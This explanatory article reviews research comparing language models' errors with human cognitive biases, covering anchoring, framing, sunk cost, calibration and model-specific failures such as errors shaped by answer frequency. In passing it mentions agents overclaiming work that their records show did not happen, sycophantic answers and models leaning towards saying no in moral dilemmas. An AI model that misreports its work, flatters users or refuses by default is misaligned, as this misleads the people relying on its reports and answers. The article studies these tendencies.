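# Are language models' errors and biases human-like, and what follows for AI agents?

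## What would make a machine's errors human-like?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers now give them tests that psychologists devised to expose systematic errors in human judgement. The models make the same errors as people on some of these tests and err in the opposite direction on others. They also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. A model's errors can therefore be "human-like" in one sense but not in another.

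### How a language model is made

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a huge collection of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (usually a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token that came next a little more probable. After enough training, the model can plausibly continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it is still a poor assistant. It may follow a user's question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

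Post-training turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions and takes actions. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also collect people's ratings of its answers and train it towards the ones raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For some tasks, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think human biases probably enter models through training, because people wrote the text, defined the instructions and gave the feedback. This explanation of where the errors come from is sensible, but it is still a guess.

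A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further to write out its thinking before it answers. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. For example, it might search the web, edit a file, run a program and use the output to choose its next step. Agents usually finish by reporting on their own work. Researchers call it overclaiming when an agent reports work or success that its own record shows did not happen.

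### How people go wrong

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced their research on human errors of judgement to 1969 (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). In their 1974 *Science* article, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they argued that people estimate probabilities with a few rules of thumb, or heuristics, which usually work well but sometimes cause serious errors. One of their examples is Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail. People think he is probably a librarian because he resembles one, and they give little weight to the fact that farmers far outnumber librarians.

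Such an error is a cognitive bias because it is systematic. Random slips tend to cancel out over many people or questions, but a bias pushes judgements in the same direction because something irrelevant affects them. Four biases come up often in research on language models.

Anchoring means being pulled towards a number or a piece of evidence because it came first. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Groups that saw a 10 gave a median answer of 25 per cent; groups that saw a 65 gave 45. The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate either 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 or the same product written from 8 down to 1. The median guesses were 512 and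 2,250. (The answer is 40,320.)

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or as losses. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked two groups to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first group read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. The second group read that 400 people would die under the certain option, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

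Escalation of commitment, also called the sunk cost effect, is the habit of continuing a failing course because of what one has already spent on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a radar-proof plane when a rival brought out a better one. Forty-one of 48 said they would spend the rest to finish it. When the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested building the same plane, 10 of 60 said they would fund it.

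Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or credit evidence for what one already believes over evidence against it. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Students who guessed something narrower, such as "going up in twos", could keep proposing sets like 8, 10, 12, hear that each one fitted, and never learn that their guess was wrong. Only six students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. On average, those six tried eight sets before answering, while the students who began with a wrong rule tried fewer than four before announcing it.

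People also tend to be overconfident. This is a failure of calibration, which is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Tversky and Kahneman cite studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time. In most of these studies, about 30 per cent of the true values fell outside the ranges.

### Cold errors and motivated ones

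Psychologists call errors "cold" when they don't come from wanting a particular answer. Wason's students had no reason to want the rule to be "going up in twos", and nobody at the wheel of fortune stood to gain from a high estimate. Tversky and Kahneman said that wishful thinking did not explain their results, and noted that several of the severe errors persisted even when subjects earned rewards for correct answers.

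Motivated reasoning is different: a wish or an interest steers the reasoning towards a conclusion, and the evidence has to follow. Wishful thinking is its plainest form, in which people rate an outcome as likelier because they want it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave the standard account of how this works. People who want to believe they will do well at university search their memories for past successes more than for failures, and build little theories about why their character suits them to study. They do not notice that the search was lopsided. There is a limit, though. In Kunda's account people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and strong contrary evidence often defeats them. (One evolutionary theory holds that people deceive themselves because it helps them to deceive others.)

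Kunda separates such directional goals from accuracy goals, where people want to be right and have no preferred answer. Accuracy goals often reduce cold errors. For example, people who expected to justify their judgements showed less anchoring. But paying people for accuracy made no difference in the wheel of fortune experiment. Kunda's explanation is that trying harder helps only if people have a better way of reasoning and can use it. Trying harder sometimes makes judgements worse. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information.

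It is hard to tell from people's behaviour which of the two kinds of error they are making. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning in cold terms. Perhaps people reached flattering conclusions only because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Escalation presents the same difficulty. Students who had "spent" the money on the doomed plane put its chance of financial success at 41 per cent on average, against 34 per cent among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this higher estimate, which looks like wishful thinking, led people to go on spending or whether they produced it afterwards to excuse the decision. An older experiment by Barry Staw suggested that people put in more because they feel responsible for the first bad decision. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating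 Escalation of Commitment* (2025) repeated that experiment with a method registered in advance and found partial support.

Language models raise the same problem. A sycophantic model, for example, shifts its answers towards what the user seems to believe or want. This looks like a person's eagerness to please, but the behaviour alone does not establish that the model wants anything.

### Four senses of "human-like"

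The simplest comparison is the error rate. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people and 46 language models on a test of everyday causal reasoning. People got 71 per cent right. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90 and 87 per cent. Those two are not human-like by this measure, since they made less than half as many errors as people did. Equal error rates would be only weak evidence of human-like errors, because two students can both score 70 per cent on an exam and miss different questions.

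Whether a model's errors are human-like also depends on their direction. Framing might change a model's answers as often as it changes people's, but make the model more cautious where it makes people take more risks. Counting only how often the answers change would miss this difference.

Another test is whether people's and models' wrong answers contain the same mix of mistakes, regardless of how often each errs. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructed wrong answers to puzzles as short programs, which a language model then sorted into seven categories of mistake or marked as unclassifiable. The models' profile across the categories resembled the human one. The resemblance was weaker for what triggered the mistakes, since order effects (the influence of the sequence in which things come) were weaker and less consistent in the models than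 in people. A related test is whether people and models tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* they did, across many models, although the two high scorers matched the human pattern less closely.

In the most demanding sense, a machine's errors are human-like only if they have the same cause as human errors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, distinguishes failures that arise because a model lacks a basic ability people have from failures that reproduce a human bias. A single wrong answer could come from either. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogBias* that behaviour alone cannot show whether a bias reflects a stable structure inside the model or sensitivity to the wording of the question. Kunda's field ran into much the same problem, but researchers can measure what happens inside a model while it answers.

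The cause of an error matters because it determines what happens in untested cases. People anchor more under time pressure and less when they expect to have to justify their answers. If a model anchors for the same reason, comparable changes should affect it in the same way, but if it anchors for a different reason, the match on the original test is no reason to expect that.

### Sorting answers and scoring shifts

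Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, sort a model's answers into three categories. An answer is rational if it follows from consistent preferences and correct use of probability, human-like if it is the irrational answer that most people give, and otherwise neither.

A pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky illustrates the human pattern. In the first, you receive 1,000 dollars and choose between a coin toss for another 1,000 and a sure 500. In the second, you receive 2,000 dollars and choose between a coin toss that may cost you 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. In both questions, the sure option leaves you with 1,500 dollars and the toss leaves you with 1,000 or 2,000, so a consistent person chooses the same option both times. Most people take the sure gain in the first question but gamble on the loss in the second. A model that gambled on the gain and accepted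 the sure loss would also be inconsistent, but not in the way people are, so it belongs in the third box.

These boxes classify a model's answers without considering how it reached them. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) classified answers separately by whether they were correct and whether they were human-like, so it could account for a right answer that rested on false facts or faulty arithmetic. The third box also groups errors that have little in common, such as a random slip and the exact reverse of a human bias.

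A signed bias score pulls these apart. The version here comes from Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. The researcher writes two versions of a question that differ only in something irrelevant, puts each to the model several times, and records which point on a numbered scale it chooses. Then

s = k × (mean with manipulation − mean without) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of points on the answer scale. The largest possible move on the scale is n − 1, so s always lies between −1 and +1. The factor k is +1 if the human bias would push answers up the scale and −1 if it would push them down, which makes a positive score a shift in the human direction whichever way the scale runs.

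In one of Malberg and colleagues' anchoring tests, a marketing manager chooses what share of a resource to allocate, from option 1 (0 per cent) to option 11 (100 per cent). A second version of the test first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent. Suppose a model's average choice is option 4 without that question and 6.5 with it, a rise from 30 to 55 per cent. The human bias is upwards, so k is +1 and the score is s = (6.5 − 4)/10 = 0.25. If the average had instead dropped by the same amount, to 1.5, the score would have been −0.25.

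A score near zero for a single question means the irrelevant detail hardly moved the average answer. An average near zero over many questions is less informative, because opposite shifts, such as +0.25 and −0.25, cancel. Kraishan therefore reports the size of the shifts as well as the signed score. Malberg and colleagues use a different formula, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

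### Why this matters for agents

Bini and colleagues note that companies increasingly use AI agents for economic and financial work that people used to do. Organisations that do this work have long experience of human error, and many of their routines guard against it, such as second signatures and outside audits. Another safeguard is to have someone other than the person who approved a project decide whether to rescue it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this safeguard in a working organisation, because most earlier evidence came from students, and found conditional support for it as a way to reduce escalation of commitment to failing projects.

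Such routines may catch agents' errors if those errors are human-like in the way that matters for the routine. The number of checkers to hire depends on the error rate. Marking down optimistic forecasts depends on the direction of the error, and would make matters worse if the agent's forecasts were already too low. Handing a project to a new decision-maker depends on why the first one persisted with it. It should work if the first was defending a reputation, but may do little if an agent persists because its earlier plan is still in the text it is working from, and its replacement reads the same text.

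In Kraishan's vignettes, anchoring shifted seven models' answers in the same direction as people's, while framing shifted them in the opposite direction. Kraishan therefore calls the usual list of human biases the wrong checklist for auditing these systems. A reviewer who asks only whether framing affects a model as it would a person can correctly answer no and still miss an equally large shift in the other direction. Experienced auditors similarly look hardest at figures that flatter the person who reported them, which will not help them find an agent's false figures if those flatter nobody.

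## Do language models fail psychology's tests the way people do?

On some psychology tests, language models make the usual human mistake more often than people do, and on others they hardly make it at all. How often they make it depends on the test, the model, and sometimes changes in wording that barely affect people.

### The first tests

The early results looked human-like. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, on twelve short problems, many of them famous. One problem describes Linda, who is outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and GPT-3 did too. It solved six of the twelve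 problems and made the usual human mistake on the other six.

Small changes to the problems broke this resemblance. One problem asks which of four cards, showing A, K, 4 and 7, you should turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choice is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose correctly, but when Binz and Schulz reordered the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Anyone who understood why the 7 matters would still have turned it over. In another problem, every taxi in a city is either blue or green, but GPT-3 gave a 20 per cent chance that the taxi in an accident was black.

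Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training data had included these problems or similar ones. Such contamination undermines a test whether the model answers correctly or makes the human error, because the web contains both the correct solutions and many descriptions of people's mistakes. Binz and Schulz therefore also gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles, and it did somewhat worse than people. In a separate analysis of paired gambles, it showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had described, including framing.

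Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, prepared 200 new items rather than use the famous ones. Each of 500 people answered four of them, and the analysis left out 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. One puzzle was to work out when a cave is half full if its bat colony doubles every day and fills it after 60 days. The answer is day 59, one doubling before the end, but 30 is tempting. GPT-1, the oldest model, answered "a lot". A late version of GPT-3 answered 30 days. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out the algebra and reached 59.

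Across 150 mathematical puzzles with traps like this, people gave the tempting answer 55 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the late version of GPT-3, 15 per cent for ChatGPT-3.5 and zero for ChatGPT-4. OpenAI's models therefore passed through a stage of making the human-like mistake. The smallest ones did not follow the question well enough to fall into the trap, and the strongest avoided it.

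### Thirty biases at once

Puzzles with one right answer cover only a small part of human error. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models on 30 biases often discussed in writing on management. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 business situations, five times each, which gave 30,000 tests. They checked 300 of these by hand and found three with flaws that might affect the result.

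Most of the shifts went in the human direction. On a scale from −1 to +1, the 20 models averaged 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. The models showed a strong reverse of status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (investors' habit of selling shares that have gained and keeping those that have lost), favouring change in both cases. The framing effect was reversed in Kraishan's vignettes, so even the direction of a well-known bias may not carry over from one test to another.

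The models also differed widely from one another. On in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, GPT-4o scored 0.00 and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.85.

No people took these tests, so the scores cannot show whether the models are more biased than people. A large average shift can also come from erratic answers as well as from bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picked its answers at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as expected, but its shifts had an average size of 0.54, against 0.36 for the models.

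### Larger biases than people's

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 on ten medical scenarios, each in two versions with the same clinical facts but different wording. GPT-4 answered in the role of 500 clinicians who varied in specialty, experience, gender and location. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that the answers showed bias in nine of the ten scenarios. When the scenario gave survival rates for lung cancer surgery, 75 per cent of the answers recommended the operation, compared with 12 per cent when it gave the matching death rates. That gap of 63 percentage points was larger than the 34-point gap among physicians.

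GPT-4's answers also depended on the order of the facts. It listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis every time when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26 per cent of the time when it began with the patient's history of lung disease. The exception among the ten biases was base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test. Clinicians find this type of problem hard, but GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

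These large gaps are weaker evidence than they look. The figure for physicians comes from earlier studies that used a similar scenario, and each bias was tested with a single pair of vignettes. The 500 clinicians were one model playing 500 roles, and changing the role made no significant difference, so the 500 responses mostly repeat the same measurement. Wang and Redelmeier also tested Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro, which showed no framing effect on the surgery question. It was also less likely to order a test when a patient pressed for one, the opposite of the human bias.

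*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas, allowing a firmer comparison. The first experiment compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. It used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

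People show omission bias, judging harm that they allow less harshly than harm that they cause. The models leaned towards inaction more strongly than people did. One question concerns a job that you hate but that helps many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models made the generous choice 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. They made it about half the time when it required them to act, while people made it about half the time in both cases.

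The models' advice also changed when a yes-or-no question was reversed, a bias that people barely share. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when you ask whether to stay on the call and not help. Cheung and colleagues tested four models and 491 people on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Reversing the question moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

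Later models don't necessarily share the preference for inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) tested two OpenAI models 1,000 times each on the trolley problem, asking whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time, and the reasoning model o1-mini 99.2 per cent. But the trolley problem is so well known that o1-mini may have learned an answer to this one question.

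### One task in full

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) describes experiments in which people and language models took account of how common things are, roughly as they should, and then condemned somebody else for doing so. In October 2026 the press covered this research, reporting that language models criticise people for reasoning that the models use themselves. Mielnik (2026), in *Uprzedzony jak… AI?*, explained the finding with the example of people who misread a positive medical test because they forget how rare the disease is, but that is a different error.

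The task begins with a man and a woman who work at the same American hospital. One is a doctor and the other is a nurse. The participant estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, learns that the man has recently performed surgery, and estimates again. (For half the participants, it is the woman who has performed surgery.) The participant also estimates what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, these answers should fit together as follows:

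odds after = odds before × (share of doctors who perform surgery ÷ share of nurses who do)

GPT-4o typically began with a 73 per cent chance that the man was the doctor, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If 60 per cent of doctors and 5 per cent of nurses performed surgery, the odds would rise twelvefold to about 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. People said that some nurses perform surgery, and their second estimates came close to what Bayes' rule requires. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered in nearly every session that exactly zero per cent of nurses do. If that were true, the man would certainly be the doctor, and the models' second estimates were at or near 100 per cent.

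In the main experiment, 348 people and 840 sessions with each model went through the same steps for a pilot and a flight attendant. After unrelated trivia questions, they read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. The table adds results from related experiments. All the human answers come from a 2019 study by Banaji and two colleagues.

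| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nurses who perform surgery | Above zero | Zero in nearly every session | Zero in nearly every session |
| Said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Median ratings of Person X (4 is neutral) | 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Money for Person X after favouring the man, and after calling the two equal | Less, and more | $0.14 and $0.15 | $0 and $0.15 |
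| Rating of Person X when the job is construction worker | Not clearly negative | Clearly negative | Clearly negative |

The models' ratings lean the same way as people's but are more extreme. The last row suggests that they lean that way for a different reason. People objected strongly when Person X expected a doctor to be a man, but much less when the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker. The models rated the assumption as objectionable for all four jobs. Their ratings also changed with the order in which the man and the woman appeared, while people's ratings did not.

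The charge of hypocrisy also fits people better than it fits the models. More doctors are men, so if a few nurses perform surgery, a man who has operated is slightly more likely to be a doctor than a woman who has, and Person X is right. But the models answered that no nurses perform surgery. In that case, both are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. The low marks the models gave for accuracy were therefore consistent with their own numbers, but those numbers do not explain why Claude gave the lowest possible mark for fairness and justice in every session.

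### Where people err and models do not

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 undergraduates on 11 judgements about cause and effect. In each, two independent causes can produce the same effect. Think of a car that will not start because of a flat battery or an empty tank. If you find that the tank is empty, you have less reason to suspect the battery. Psychologists call this explaining away, and Dettki and colleagues measured it as

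EA = P(battery flat, given no start and a full tank) − P(battery flat, given no start and an empty tank)

If a car won't start, learning that the tank is empty should make a dead battery seem less likely. People made too little of this adjustment, with a score of about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. Before you know whether the car starts, the fuel gauge gives you no information about the battery, but people still treated one cause as evidence about the other. Most models did not make this error. The models' answers across the 11 judgements still followed a similar pattern to people's, with rank correlations of up to about 0.85. A model's answers can therefore correlate highly with people's even if it doesn't make the typical human errors.

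People's low score may be less of a mistake than it appears. Dettki and colleagues described each participant's answers with a formula for the probability of the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause, when present, works (produces the effect), and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces it. Suppose each cause is present half the time and always works, and unmentioned causes never produce the effect. If the car doesn't start, the chance of a flat battery is 1 when the tank is full and 0.5 when it is empty, so EA is 0.5. Now suppose each cause works only half the time, and unmentioned causes, such as a broken starter motor, produce the effect 20 per cent of the time. The two chances become 0.75 and 0.57, and EA falls to 0.18 without any error in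 reasoning.

By this measure, people allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models did. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions never specified whether to consider such causes. Because the formula assumes that the stated causes are independent, treating one as evidence about the other still counts as an error. But outside the laboratory, where descriptions leave things out, a model that relies entirely on the stated causes could do worse than people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that human shortcuts often succeed, so a bias should be judged by how well it performs in the world.

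### Objections to the tests, and designs that answer them

The usual remedy for contamination is to write new problems, but a new problem can have the same solution as an old one. One type of puzzle that Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3 asks how long four people need to tailor four jackets if seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours. GPT-3 solved 2 per cent of these puzzles unaided and 92 per cent after seeing two solved examples, because the answer is always the time stated in the puzzle. A model trained on a few such puzzles could likewise solve new ones by repeating the stated time.

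Dettki and colleagues removed the familiar subject matter by replacing words such as "interest rates" with random strings of letters and digits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in almost the same way with and without the original words, so it can't have been answering from memory of the stories. Smaller and older models were more sensitive to the change. Dettki and colleagues had no human answers to the random-string versions, so they could run this check only on the models.

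Wording is a harder problem. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices, and they concluded that earlier findings about those choices do not stand. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. The models leaned towards "no", even where "no" meant agreeing. This supports what Cheung and colleagues found but does not explain it, since the bias could be towards the word itself, its position in the list of options, or rejecting whatever someone proposes.

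Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by varying each one independently, over 20 dilemmas and ten newer models. The first step is to ask whether the model approves of an action and whether it opposes it, once with "yes" listed first and once with "no" listed first. Let d₁ and d₂ be the model's lean towards "yes" in these two arrangements, on a scale where −1 means that it always answers "no". Then

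effect of the word = (d₁ + d₂)/2, and effect of position = (d₁ − d₂)/2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, d₁ was −0.91. Huang split this into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for position, which implies that d₂ was −0.49. The model favored the word "no" and whichever option came last, and these two biases added together when "no" was last.

To test whether models also prefer approving to rejecting, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no such preference. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary yes–no comparison (−0.08) but had a bias of +0.42 towards approval with neutral labels. A simple reversed-question test would therefore have flagged Sonnet 4.5's superficial bias and missed GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for approval. Huang also let models state their decisions in free text, which a second model classified. These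 decisions agreed well with the models' earlier ratings on numerical scales (the median correlation was 0.87), so a model can have a fairly stable view that a yes–no question fails to measure.

Even when a test uses new problems and careful wording, a matching answer doesn't show that the model reached it the way a person would. Hagendorff and colleagues, who describe GPT-3's mistakes as intuitive, warn that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways from people. If models and people share a process, changes that strengthen or weaken a bias in people should do the same in models. One such change varied the job that Person X made a claim about, and the models did not follow the human pattern. If models matched people across many such changes, that would be good evidence of a similar process, but not proof.

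Comparing models with people requires human answers to the same questions the models see, but many studies take their human results from older experiments that were worded differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, built a common format in which one file generates both the web page for human participants and the prompt for a model. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on everyday reasoning about objects and people, ran 50 models on them, and repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants. On text-only experiments, the best model's average answers had a squared correlation of 0.59 with people's. The squared correlation between two halves of the human sample was 0.93, so most of the model's shortfall is a real difference between the model and people.

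A squared correlation would be just as high for a model whose answers fell wherever people's rose. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers. Repeated answers from one model varied far less than answers from different people, so the researchers had to ask each model to estimate how a whole group would respond. More sessions with the same model do not solve this. Huang points out that the study's 1.35 million trials made the measurements on each dilemma steadier but still covered only 20 dilemmas.

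## Which errors do models make that people do not?

Psychologists designed their tests to reveal human errors, so a model could pass all of them and still have weaknesses that people don't have. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses in *Embers of Autoregression* by asking which simple tasks should be hard for a system pretrained to predict the next word of web text.

### Right answers that are rare

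One test asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding needs no judgement, since moving each letter back 13 places gives the only right answer. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was a jumble like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task. Puzzle forums use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers, but a 12-place shift is rarer. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

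Counting gives the simplest illustration of the cause. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly, but it also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, and Bayes' rule shows how that can affect the answer:

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits this question, and the second how common the answer is in general. Suppose there are 29 letters. A perfect counter gives 29 a fit of 1 and 30 a fit of 0, so how common each number is makes no difference. Now suppose the model's count is imprecise, with a fit of 0.6 for 29 and 0.4 for 30, and that 30 is three times as common. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for 29 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for 30, so the model favours 30 by two to one, although its count fits 29 better. If there were 30 letters and the count were equally imprecise,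 the right answer would win by 1.8 to 0.4, and the model would seem able to count.

These numbers are invented. McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's answers should come out as if it did this sum, without supposing that it literally does. *Why think step by step?* (2023) supports their argument with an experiment on models trained on artificial data. The worse a model's training data prepared it to work out the probability of one thing given another, the closer its answers came to how common each thing was overall.

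McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it handles as single tokens, and it got 99.9 per cent right. This is evidence against the objection that letter puzzles are unfair to models because they process tokens rather than letters.

The effect shrinks in stronger models, as the calculation predicts. If the fit improves to 0.9 against 0.1, the model gives 29 a 75 per cent chance when 29 is right, and 30 a 96 per cent chance when 30 is right. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than older models overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ran from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. When o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time, but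 it used far more thinking tokens than when using the first letters, a sign that the task was still harder for it.

*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-5. On 1,681 short programs that compare two numbers, GPT-5 used more tokens and was less accurate when the programs had an unusual form, and raising its token limit did not fix this. GPT-5 is several generations behind OpenAI's best models, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. For decoding tasks, an agent can avoid the problem by writing and running a small program that works equally well on common and rare sentences.

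### Easy questions that look like hard ones

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain, and made similar changes to 29 other riddles. Nine models solved 84.9 per cent of the real riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones, while 100 people solved 50.5 per cent of the real riddles and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

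Memorisation explains much of this. Some models could continue a riddle almost word for word from its first 40 per cent. Models that had memorised a riddle in this way were more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same failure in 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, where models gave stock solutions that no longer fitted.

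The mirror-image percentages are not a clean comparison between models and people, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen most of them. A person who knew the cowboy riddle well might also blurt out "the horse". None of the models used extended thinking, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed the change. The experiment is good evidence that familiar wording can mislead a model, but weaker evidence that it could never mislead a person in the same way.

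Models can fail at tasks far easier than ones they can do, and the size of this gap has no close human parallel. An employer can safely assume that a job candidate who can do research-level physics can also count 29 letters, because people's harder skills usually depend on easier ones. A model learns both skills from text and rewards, and nothing guarantees that it learns the easier one first.

The newest systems still have this problem. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks OpenAI second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a hard set of physics problems. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two new OpenAI models, gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis' overall index but lost 14 on a test of questions about software, where it more often left out key facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain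 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the drop in Sol's score, which shows that a model can score higher overall and still get worse at some tasks.

### Labels that carry no information

Merely relabelling two moral dilemmas changed models' choices in Oh and Demberg's experiments. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found a similar effect in a task with no content. Models had to choose between two words as if tossing a coin, so each word should have come up half the time, but the words themselves influenced the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun", Claude Sonnet 4.5 "moon" and "human", and Qwen 3 "day".

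McCoy and colleagues think next-word prediction should make models sensitive to small differences in wording and layout. In pretraining, these differences help predict what comes next. For example, a numbered list in a legal contract continues differently from one in a quiz. Nothing separately marks which features of a question matter and which are incidental, so the model has to learn this from examples, and it learns it imperfectly. The order of information can have a similar influence, including when an agent reads search results.

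### Invented facts

A language model predicts the next word, so it can always produce an answer in the right form. When asked for a minor politician's birth date, it can give a date even if it hasn't learned the right one, and the invented date reads just like a true one. Web pages seldom answer a question with "I don't know", so pretraining gives models little practice in declining to answer.

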